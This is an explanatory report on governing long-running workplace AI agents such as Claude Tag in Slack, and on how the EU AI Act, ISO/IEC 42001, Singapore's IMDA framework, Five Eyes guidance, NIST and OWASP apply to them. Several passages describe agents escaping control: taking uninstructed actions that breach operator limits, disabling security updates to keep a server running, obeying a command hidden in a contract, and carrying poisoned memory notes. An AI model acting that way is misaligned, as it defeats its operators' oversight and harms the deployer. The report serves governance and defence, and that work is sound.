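# Governing long-running AI agents in private workplace channels: the existing frameworks and their gaps

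## How these agents work, and why they are hard to supervise

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal someone set. If someone asks about a late invoice, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent can search the company's files, correct the entry in the accounting system and message the supplier. During 2026 several large vendors released agents that work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, the messaging programs many organisations use for daily conversation. These agents can take requests from a whole team and keep working long after the people who asked have turned to something else.

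Both programs divide conversation into channels, each with its own members, and into threads, which are replies under a single message. A private channel is open only to its members. The term here also covers direct messages (DMs) and group messages, which are closed in the same way, except where a sentence names one kind. An agent is long-running when it works on one task for hours or days, or on a standing task with no end date. It works asynchronously when the person who asked is not watching. The provider is the company that makes the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

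Deployers already have many agents to track. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its console for managing them. That count includes agents of every kind, so it does not measure how many work unattended in chat channels.

### One session of Claude Tag

On 23 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, a version of its Claude model that works inside Slack. Before anyone can use it, an administrator connects it to the company's tools, channel by channel. In a channel, Claude acts through service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. Those accounts and their permissions form its agent identity. Everyone in a channel has the same access through Claude, whatever their own permissions are.

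An example from Anthropic shows how the product worked as of October 2026. Jordan belongs to a channel of 19 people preparing a product launch. At 9:02 he types @Claude and asks what is still open. His message starts a session, which is one continuous piece of agent work, usually tied to one conversation thread. The system then gives the thread a sandbox, an isolated cloud computer where Claude can read documents and run code. Two threads in the same channel get separate sandboxes and do not share state directly.

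The model then works in a loop. It takes a step with one of its tools, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it treats the task as finished. In Jordan's case, it reads fourteen threads and compares them with the launch plan in the company's online drive. Its first reply is a checklist, which it edits in place as it works. Slack sends no notification when a message is edited, so the thread looks idle for four minutes. At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, asks Claude to add some vendor quotes. Sam did not start the session, but anyone in the channel can redirect it by replying in the thread. A Stop button halts the work, and Claude then posts the name of whoever pressed it.

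At 9:08 the result appears in the thread. It could also be a chart, a web page or a draft pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review). A few minutes after Claude finishes its turn, the system releases the sandbox. When someone replies, that afternoon or the next week, the same session normally resumes in a new sandbox.

The transcript makes the restart possible. It is the full record of a session, including everything the agent received and wrote, and its tool calls with their results. Anthropic stores it in its own systems. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, each delivery in July 2026 also ended with a link to the transcript, which anyone in the channel could open. An audit log records only who or what took each action, and when. It might show an investigator that Claude's account opened a contract at 9:04, but the investigator would need the transcript to find out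 which sentence in the contract led Claude to email the supplier.

An agent's memory, the notes it saves and reads again in later sessions, also outlasts the sandbox. Claude keeps notes for each channel. It also saves notes from public channels for the whole workspace, and these reach every channel. A mistaken note can therefore affect people's work weeks later, including people who never saw the conversation it came from.

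The same loop that handles six minutes of work also handles tasks that last for days. These longer tasks are usually a series of separate working turns, linked by the thread, the transcript and the memory. Files that exist only in the sandbox disappear between turns, which is why Anthropic advises users to have Claude save drafts elsewhere as it works. Anyone checking the state of a five-day task on its third day may have to look in Slack, the provider's records and every connected system the agent has changed.

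### Work that starts without a request

A routine is a standing task that starts on a schedule or in response to an event, without a new request. Anthropic's *Set up routines* described three kinds in July 2026. Claude can run a job at set times, such as a summary of open threads every weekday at nine, watch named channels for a topic, or follow a pull request and react when something changes. A routine has the same permissions as a typed request in its channel, and any member of the channel can list, edit or disable it. It keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if someone removes them from the channel.

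With a routine, a person chooses the task and the timing. Claude Tag can also schedule its own tasks, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents as a way of "pursuing a project autonomously over hours or days". In that case, the person sets the goal, and the agent decides when to return to it and what to do next.

In "ambient" mode, even the goal can come from the agent. At the June launch, Claude would follow up on neglected threads and volunteer information only if someone had enabled this. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* told users that month that, by default, Claude acted only when tagged. By July, Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* described unprompted replies as normal behaviour that any channel member could reduce.

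The mechanism changed again on 13 August. Until then, a small classifier had decided whether to respond to each new message separately. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced that Claude would instead weigh messages in the context of the channel. It can reply, start deeper work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or stay silent. In Anthropic's example, one engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence. Neither asks for help, but Claude opens an investigation and brings them both in. Anthropic reports that Claude is roughly 30% better at deciding when to respond, but does not give the original error rate. Any member can switch automatic responses off, and the agent stays within the permissions an administrator has set. Still, a deployer who last assessed the product in June would by late August have had an agent that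 could start an investigation nobody had asked for.

### Comparable products

Claude Tag is one of a group of increasingly similar products. xAI's Grok Bot includes Team Bots, which have their own Slack handle and take work from anyone in a channel. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, as of 12 November 2026 one Bot could hand work to another by sending an asynchronous message that wakes it, and users could tell Bots not to do this but had no setting to prevent it. xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, updated the same day, calls a Bot "a durable AI teammate" and notes that it saves memories without asking first. Slack's owner, Salesforce, launched Slack Code on 20 August 2026. As Nuñez reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026), it gives coding agents from several companies a dedicated channel for each project, and Slack added a tab with the live status of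 every agent session and a stop button. According to Slack's developer guidance, *Agent design*, as of November 2026 a coding channel takes its privacy setting from the channel where the request was made, so work requested in a private channel also takes place in a private channel.

OpenAI announced its workspace agents in April 2026. They run on a schedule or take requests in Slack, and they "can keep working even when you're away" (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*). According to an undated OpenAI help page, they work in private channels and can answer automatically in public ones. Microsoft has several overlapping products. Its Channel Agent gives a Teams channel its own agent that draws on the channel's conversations and meetings, according to an undated Microsoft setup guide. Microsoft also planned to add a view to Teams in October 2026 that lists long-running Copilot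 activity. On 17 November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* the general availability of a combined workspace where employees can hand a whole workflow to an agent called Cowork. The same day, Microsoft began releasing another product, Autopilot, to customers in its Frontier early-access programme.

### Three conditions that weaken ordinary checks

Companies have run unattended software for decades, such as backup scripts that work for hours every night. A script's steps are fixed, so an engineer who reads it once knows roughly what it will do each time. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based on what it finds. Checks beforehand can cover little more than its goal and permissions, so more depends on checks during and after the work. Duration, asynchrony and privacy each weaken a different one of these three checks.

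Step-by-step review works less well the longer an agent runs. Jordan could read the whole record of a six-minute session, but after three days the record is longer than anyone with another job will read. Anthropic advises users to set tasks up so that they read "the proof, not the transcript", checking everything in a new channel at first and less as the agent's output holds up. This is a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who checks only the result can miss that the agent reached it improperly, for example by opening a file it should not have opened. A long run of good results also encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right.

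Running many agents at once makes the reading problem worse. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that engineers end up working with "dozens of agents at a time". Cognition's merged pull requests had risen tenfold in a few months while its headcount grew by about 40%, or roughly a sevenfold increase per employee. These are a vendor's figures about its own staff, and they don't measure the quality of the code. Wang said a person still approves every merge, but he suspected this might end within a year.

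An agent that works asynchronously can make choices when nobody is watching. Someone sitting beside a new colleague can say "not that folder" before the colleague opens it. Claude Tag runs in the cloud and, according to Anthropic's *Getting started*, continues after users close Slack, so it may make a choice at three in the morning that nobody can object to until nine. Replies and stop buttons help only while someone is watching, and they come too late for actions the agent has already completed. xAI warns, for example, that sending "Stop now" to a Grok Bot does not undo such actions. One remedy is a checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. This restores supervision for that one decision, but the work stops until the person answers.

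Vendors rely most on colleagues to notice an agent's mistakes, and privacy weakens that check. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, as saying that when Claude works in a channel "everyone can see it" and steer it. This offers some protection in a channel of several hundred people, where someone from another team may recognise a wrong figure, but little in a private channel of three. In a one-to-one DM, the only person who could notice a mistake is the user, who has gone off to do something else. Claude Tag's DMs also had no Stop button in October 2026, and the agent uses the person's own connected accounts in DMs, so its work appears under that person's name.

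Wu also recommended DMs for very sensitive material such as personnel data. This makes sense for confidentiality, but DMs are where the fewest people can catch a mistake, and mistakes with such material could do the most harm.

### The problems that result

Accountability means that an identifiable person had authority over each thing the agent does, can be asked to explain it and has to put it right. Even in the launch-week example, several parties could be accountable: Jordan made the request, Sam changed it, an administrator granted the access and Anthropic built the system. Accountability is harder to assign for a routine whose creator has left the company, and an investigation that the agent began on its own has no requester.

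Auditability means that someone who was not there can reconstruct from records what the agent did, on whose instruction and using what information. When a team does a job together, its members remember much of this, and an investigator can interview them. When an agent works unattended for three days in a private channel, there may be no human witness, and then anything missing from the records is lost. Who holds the records also matters. With Claude Tag, the provider holds the transcript, while the deployer or its other suppliers usually hold the logs of the connected systems.

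Failure detection means that a responsible person learns the work has gone wrong while there is still time to limit the damage. The detection delay is the time between the start of the failure and that moment. It matters more in long tasks because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a currency on Monday may have put the wrong figure into forty documents by Thursday. Visible breakdowns are easier to detect, but even they can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic assured users that they would get a reply if the agent could not continue. By October it had changed this to "usually", and told users to treat a thread that stays silent well past the expected time as stuck. Someone therefore has to know roughly how long the task should take and remember to check on it. Watching for silence does not catch a wrong answer that arrives on time with every item on the checklist ticked.

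## Which frameworks apply, and what force they have

A company that wants to govern an agent like the one in Jordan's channel can turn to about ten published frameworks. They come from a legislature, an international standards body, several governments and a community of security volunteers. Before reading any of them closely, it helps to know what kind of thing each one governs and what happens to a company that ignores it.

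Only the European Union's AI Act is law, and regulators can fine a company that breaks it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies, and customers may ask to see the certificate. Most of the other frameworks are government guidance, which carries no penalty. The list of agentic risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, is non-binding industry guidance.

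Ignoring guidance can still be expensive. The consultancy KPMG (2026) wrote that regulators and others might come to use another voluntary draft, a US cybersecurity profile for AI, as a benchmark for diligence. That is only a forecast, but the same could happen with guidance on agents. After a leak, a regulator or an insurer could ask why a company had given its agent a kind of access that six national security agencies had advised against. Guidance also becomes binding on a company that promises in a contract to follow it.

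Some frameworks govern a whole organisation, while others govern a software system, one agent or a single action. An auditor checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how it manages all of its AI, and might never look at Jordan's session. Under a rule about single actions, someone would have to decide whether Claude may email a supplier without asking first.

### When a workplace agent is high-risk under EU law

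The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, organisations that use them there, and companies elsewhere whose systems' output is used in the EU. The Act bans a few practices, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems and requires some transparency about others. Separate rules apply to companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that make general-purpose models.

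The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, is generally high-risk. An agent in a chat program will rarely meet that description. The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment. The employment entry covers AI intended for:

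- recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates;
- decisions that affect the terms of someone's work, their promotion or their dismissal;
- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work.

An agent does not become high-risk just because it works in an office. When Claude reads fourteen threads and lists what is still open before a launch, that is not a listed use. But suppose Jordan's head of department sets up a routine that reads the channel every Friday and scores each member on how quickly they reply, for annual reviews. The company would then be using the same model, in the same channel and with the same permissions, to evaluate its staff, which is a listed use.

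Task allocation is harder to classify. An agent that hands out support tickets in strict rotation ignores individual behaviour, but one that sends the difficult tickets to whoever has closed them fastest probably takes it into account. In Anthropic's August example, Claude drew two engineers into an investigation because of what they had posted. This loosely matches people to work, but it probably falls outside the list because the purpose was to fix a bug and Claude did not assess either engineer.

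A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6 gives four situations in which this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. An agent that only converts job applications into a common format could qualify. The provider must document its reasoning before putting such a system on the market.

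None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Friday scores are profiling, so they remain high-risk even if a manager reads them sceptically and makes every final decision herself.

The deployer often decides what a general-purpose agent is for. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. In the Friday example, those duties could fall on Jordan's employer even though Anthropic built the agent. The article sets no threshold for how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A standing routine that scores staff looks like one. It is less clear whether a manager's single request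 in a DM to rank five applicants counts, and her employer may never learn that she asked.

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the date that matters for a workplace agent. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

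Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for a product that changes as quickly as Claude Tag did in the summer of 2026. A provider or deployer that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

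Some obligations already apply to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Data protection law and employment law also apply, whatever the agent's risk class.

### A certificate for the organisation

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, checks and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, so both Anthropic and Jordan's employer could be certified.

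Its main clauses cover the organisation's situation, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. An annex lists controls. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses the controls that address them and explains in writing why it has left any out. Auditors then check whether it does what it has committed to. A related standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

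The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a customer given a certificate by an agent's provider should check its scope. The certificate may cover how the provider develops the agent, but it cannot cover the permissions that the customer's administrator grants. Certification also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives special legal weight to European standards that the EU has formally recognised, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not in itself one of these.

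In a 2026 keynote on the history of AI standards for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff noted that "No consensus standards yet exist for agents". A consensus standard is one that interested parties have agreed through a recognised standards body. A vendor can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate covers the vendor's AI management system, not its agent.

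### Government guidance written for agents

Singapore was early to publish guidance specifically for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, issued version 1.5 on 20 May after more than 60 companies had commented. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses both organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. As guidance, it sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

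IMDA divides the organisation's work into four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and giving users what they need to act responsibly. This includes advice on agent identity, approval at important steps, logging and the division of responsibility with vendors. IMDA treats the four dimensions as a cycle, so a company that finds an anomaly during monitoring should reassess the risks.

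The assessment starts from a use case and considers the agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. These can vary separately. For example, an agent may be free to search every file as it sees fit but unable to change any of them. IMDA then lists factors that make harm more serious, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make harm more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside systems.

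Under these factors, risk in the launch channel varies by task. Claude's checklist is low in impact because anyone can correct it. An email to a supplier ranks higher, and IMDA gives messages to outside parties as an example of an action that is hard to undo. Claude Tag's memory adds to the risk if the agent can also reach sensitive data. Having an outside company run the agent also adds to the risk, because this can limit what the deployer sees and controls.

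One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such an assessment into rules. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore sets rules for each type of action instead of giving the agent a single rating.

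IMDA calls the framework a living document and released version 1.5 four months after the first version. The new version separates companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them, and adds advice on automation bias and on managing small changes to complex systems. A contract that requires compliance with the Singapore framework should therefore name the version. Version 1.5 also includes a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can use through Slack. Among other precautions, IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for extended periods. Because OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, this advice does not automatically apply to every commercial agent.

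Six security agencies, two from the United States and one each from Australia (the Australian Signals Directorate), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It is also advisory, and it addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The guidance covers security, which it treats broadly enough to include harm from an agent's own behaviour as well as from attackers.

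The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's wide permissions to approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions once at start-up and not at each request.
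- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarting it.
- **Structural:** agents and tools depend on one another, so one error can spread through all of them.
- **Accountability:** scattered records and opaque reasoning make it hard to find out what caused an action.

The recommended practices follow four stages, each with its own main audience: design, development, deployment and operation. A company that buys Claude Tag counts as an operator, so the advice on deployment and operation is meant for it directly. It can use the advice on design and development to question the vendor. The guidance covers the agentic system as a whole but also recommends giving each agent a distinct identity. The agencies want organisations to manage all this within their existing cybersecurity programmes, not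 as a separate discipline.

Their advice on what to use agents for is stricter than Singapore's. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never with broad or unrestricted access. A company that followed this literally would not give an agent any personnel data, which conflicts with Wu's suggestion to handle such data in DMs. IMDA would have the company weigh the risks of this use against its benefits and then decide how to limit it.

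In 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an addendum on agents to its AI Technical Standard, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The addendum gives best-practice advice to government agencies that explore, develop or use agentic systems. The standard's existing requirements still apply to those agencies, but neither document imposes duties on private companies.

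The addendum covers a system's life from governance and workflow design, through testing and monitoring, to shutdown. Digital Watch reports that it recommends central oversight points called "control towers". The addendum also covers how to securely remove an agent's memory, tools and logs when an agency retires the agent. Such removal would matter for a product like Claude Tag, whose notes can outlast the work that produced them.

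### NIST's framework and its unfinished work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops technical standards and guidelines, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, before the current workplace agents appeared. The framework is voluntary and addresses any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

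NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. The other three can apply to a particular system. "Map" means establishing the system's context and risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. For the launch agent, mapping would include finding out what the channel's service accounts can access, and managing would include deciding whether to narrow that access.

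NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has also extended the framework with profiles for particular settings. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

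NIST also plans control overlays for agents, which would be more concrete. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supporting guidance. An overlay for agents could, for example, spell out what an administrator has to do to apply least privilege, the general rule that an account gets only the access it needs.

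The concept paper proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Both agent overlays were still proposals as of 20 October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The only overlay with an outline open for discussion was for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies but does not act.

The wording of that title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". An "SI agent" in recent NIST documents may therefore be an ordinary AI agent. Older publications keep their original wording, so anyone searching for NIST's guidance needs both terms.

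On 17 February 2026 NIST launched a programme devoted to agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, support open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and fund research on agent security and identity. The initiative contains no requirements for deployers. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises "voluntary guidelines" that will inform industry's standards.

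Two consultations were open at the launch, one of them on the security of agents. In the other, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations use agents and how existing identity standards might apply to them. Their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, dated 5 February, was a draft for a possible demonstration project and contained no finished rules.

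Much of what NIST has published since then is groundwork for later guidance. In May it released *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a report on the security consultation. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also thought that established cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting, and they asked the government for implementation guidance, which the report does not provide.

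The identity consultation drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's 27 August blog post, *Back to the Future*, used them to describe bad practices in current deployments, such as lending an agent a person's own login or asking people to approve so many requests that they stop reading them. NIST promised further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. The next post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. The demonstration project was still being planned in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which describes a conference session on the responses.

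*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closest of the October documents to addressing long-running agents. NIST wrote it with NSA and CISA, the two US agencies that also worked on the Five Eyes guidance. It gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents "on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision", and the agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

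The practices centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. In the launch channel, Claude might open a restricted folder against its instructions and without anyone asking it to, which would count if the breach was significant. If Claude emailed a supplier because an attacker had hidden a command in a contract, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the email as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. A deployer that uses these practices therefore still needs its ordinary security procedures for attacks.

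The most recent of these publications, from 9 November, is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft guide to attacks on machine-learning systems. It focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the available defences, and is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

### An industry list of agentic risks

OWASP began with the security of web applications and is best known for its "top ten" lists. In December 2025 its generative AI project published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which addresses people who build, secure or operate agents. Each entry describes a type of failure in an agentic application and ways to prevent it:

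1. An attacker redirects the agent's goal.
2. The agent misuses its tools.
3. Someone abuses the agent's identity or privileges.
4. A component from a supplier is compromised.
5. The agent runs code that nobody intended.
6. False information corrupts its memory or context.
7. Agents communicate insecurely.
8. One failure sets off others.
9. People place too much trust in the agent.
10. The agent itself goes rogue.

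A security team can use the list to test a particular deployment. For the sixth entry, for example, the team would check whether an outsider could plant a false note in a public channel that Claude then carries into every other channel. Companies are not required to consult the list, but one that doesn't may miss a kind of attack that others already know about.

OWASP's work carries some additional weight because government guidance cites it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material to organisations working out how someone might attack their agents. IMDA refers its readers to a longer OWASP catalogue of agentic threats.

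### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Issuer and date | Addressed to | Force, and the cost of ignoring it | Structure | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union; in force since 1 August 2024; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Providers and deployers, among others | Law; fines | Bans, high-risk duties, transparency duties | An AI system, mainly by its intended purpose |
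| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC; December 2023 | Organisations that provide or use AI | Certifiable standard; no certificate to show customers | Management requirements and a catalogue of controls | The organisation |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | IMDA; 20 May 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents, built or bought | Official guidance; no direct penalty | Four dimensions | A use case, down to types of action |
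| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies; 1 May 2026 | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Official guidance; no direct penalty | Five risk categories; practices for four stages | An agentic system and each agent in it |
| Agentic addendum to the AI Technical Standard | Australia's Digital Transformation Agency; 2026 | Australian government agencies | Official guidance; the standard's own requirements still apply to agencies | Stages of a system's life | An agentic system |
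| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST; January 2023; revision in progress | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Voluntary guidance; no direct penalty | Four functions | The organisation ("govern"); a system (the other three) |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST; 17 February 2026 | Industry, standards bodies and researchers | Work programme; no requirements to ignore | Three pillars | Nothing directly; its subject is agents and their protocols |
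| Control overlays for agents | NIST; concept paper August 2025; agent overlays still proposals | Organisations that use agents | Proposal; nothing to comply with yet | Selected SP 800-53 controls | A system, by type of use |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | NIST, NSA and CISA; October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents; possibly deployers | Voluntary guidance; no direct penalty | Ten practices in five stages | Incidents caused by an agent's uninstructed actions |
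| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP; December 2025 | People who build, secure or operate agents | Industry list; no penalty | Ten risks with countermeasures | An agentic application |

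## Granting access and tracing it to a person

Before Claude can read a contract or email a supplier, someone at the company has to give it access. That decision limits what the agent can do. If something goes wrong, an investigator will want to know who granted the access and who used it.

### Limits that work overnight

A company can limit an agent's action-space and its autonomy, the two measures IMDA uses to describe what an agent can do. An agent that can only run code in a sandbox has a small action-space. The space grows when the company connects the agent to internal systems or outside services, or lets it change data as well as read it. An agent that operates a computer through the screen and keyboard has a very large action-space, because it can do almost anything a person could do there.

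An agent with a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one with instructions to use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved, for which IMDA gives four levels:

- **Agent proposes, human operates:** a person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate:** the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and a person can pause it or take over at any time.
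- **Agent operates, human approves:** the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example before it deletes a database.
- **Agent operates, human observes:** the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Suppose Claude spends three days preparing Jordan's product launch. If a person had to approve every action, the work would stop each evening. The company would do better to choose a level of oversight for each type of action, as Dayos does. A person could just observe Claude's work on the checklist, but would need to approve an email to a supplier before Claude sends it.

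Some levels also assume that a person is present. In the afternoon, Sam can redirect Claude by replying in the thread, which looks like collaboration. At three in the morning nobody is reading the thread, so unless a checkpoint makes Claude wait, it is working under observation at best, even though its settings haven't changed.

A small action-space is therefore the more practical limit for unattended work. If Claude's account can't send email outside the company, that limit applies all night without anyone staying awake to enforce it, and the rest of the task can continue.

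IMDA advises companies to build such limits into the system rather than rely on prompts. Removing the email tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. Claude Tag lets administrators write standing instructions for each channel, but Anthropic describes these as guidance and warns administrators not to rely on them to block actions. By default, any channel member who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can also edit the channel's instructions.

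### How much access to grant

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise against broad access mainly because an agent's privileges determine how much damage it can do. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents start to trust the procurement agent's output. When an attacker takes over one of the procurement agent's tools, the fraudulent payments look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs, which delays detection.

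The agencies also think the field is too immature for agents to be given wide access. They point to gaps in security tools, standards and evaluation methods. Until these improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues for more access. Anthropic concluded from its own use of the product that each connected system makes the others more useful. Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query into an answer that no single tool could give. According to Anthropic, the teams that get the most from Claude give it "generous access from the start" and cut back later.

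Anthropic's account of its own product includes no figures and describes only the benefits. Teams that grant generous access may also be the most enthusiastic users, so the access may not explain their results. The agencies' procurement case is a scenario, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

Anthropic and the agencies agree more closely on how to begin. Anthropic's post advises companies to start with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail and then add access "one deliberate grant at a time". The agencies recommend expanding access and autonomy in phases. Under either approach, the launch channel's administrator could start by granting read access to the launch plan and consider supplier email later.

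They still disagree about how far access should eventually go. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, excludes work on an unannounced product launch. Few companies would find much use for an office agent under that rule. The agencies have a stronger case for starting with limited access, because an administrator can add access in minutes but cannot recall a document that 19 people have read.

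Combining sources can also expose sensitive information. A list of supplier prices and a draft delivery schedule may each be harmless, but together they reveal the launch date and the profit margin. In NIST's concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues ask how a company could judge how sensitive such combined data is and whether the user is entitled to see it, but they don't offer an answer.

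### Acting as the user, or as itself

An agent can get its access in two ways. It can borrow a person's permissions, or it can have accounts of its own.

When the agent acts as the user, Jordan first links his own account, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The agent then presents a token issued for Jordan. The connected system checks what Jordan may open and records the action under his name. Slack's GitHub integration works this way, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor that is also an Anthropic partner. The integration shows each person only the code they could already see on GitHub, a service where companies store and review code.

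Anthropic uses this model for one-to-one DMs with Claude, but gives two reasons against it in shared channels. The first is that agents now work long after the person who asked has logged off. The second is that when three engineers and a product manager are directing Claude in one thread, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. Using personal accounts could also give others in the channel access to someone's private documents.

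With agent identity, Claude uses its own service accounts instead. It has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity shared across a workspace's public channels. The connected systems record Claude's actions under its service accounts, so an investigator can tell them apart from Jordan's. An administrator can also revoke an identity once to end its access everywhere.

| | Agent acts as the user | Agent has its own identity |
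|---|---|---|
| Where Claude Tag uses it | One-to-one DMs | Channels and group messages |
| Whose permissions apply | The user's | Those an administrator gave Claude there |
| Who can use the access | That user | By default, anyone in the conversation |
| Name in the connected system's log | Usually the user's | Claude's account |
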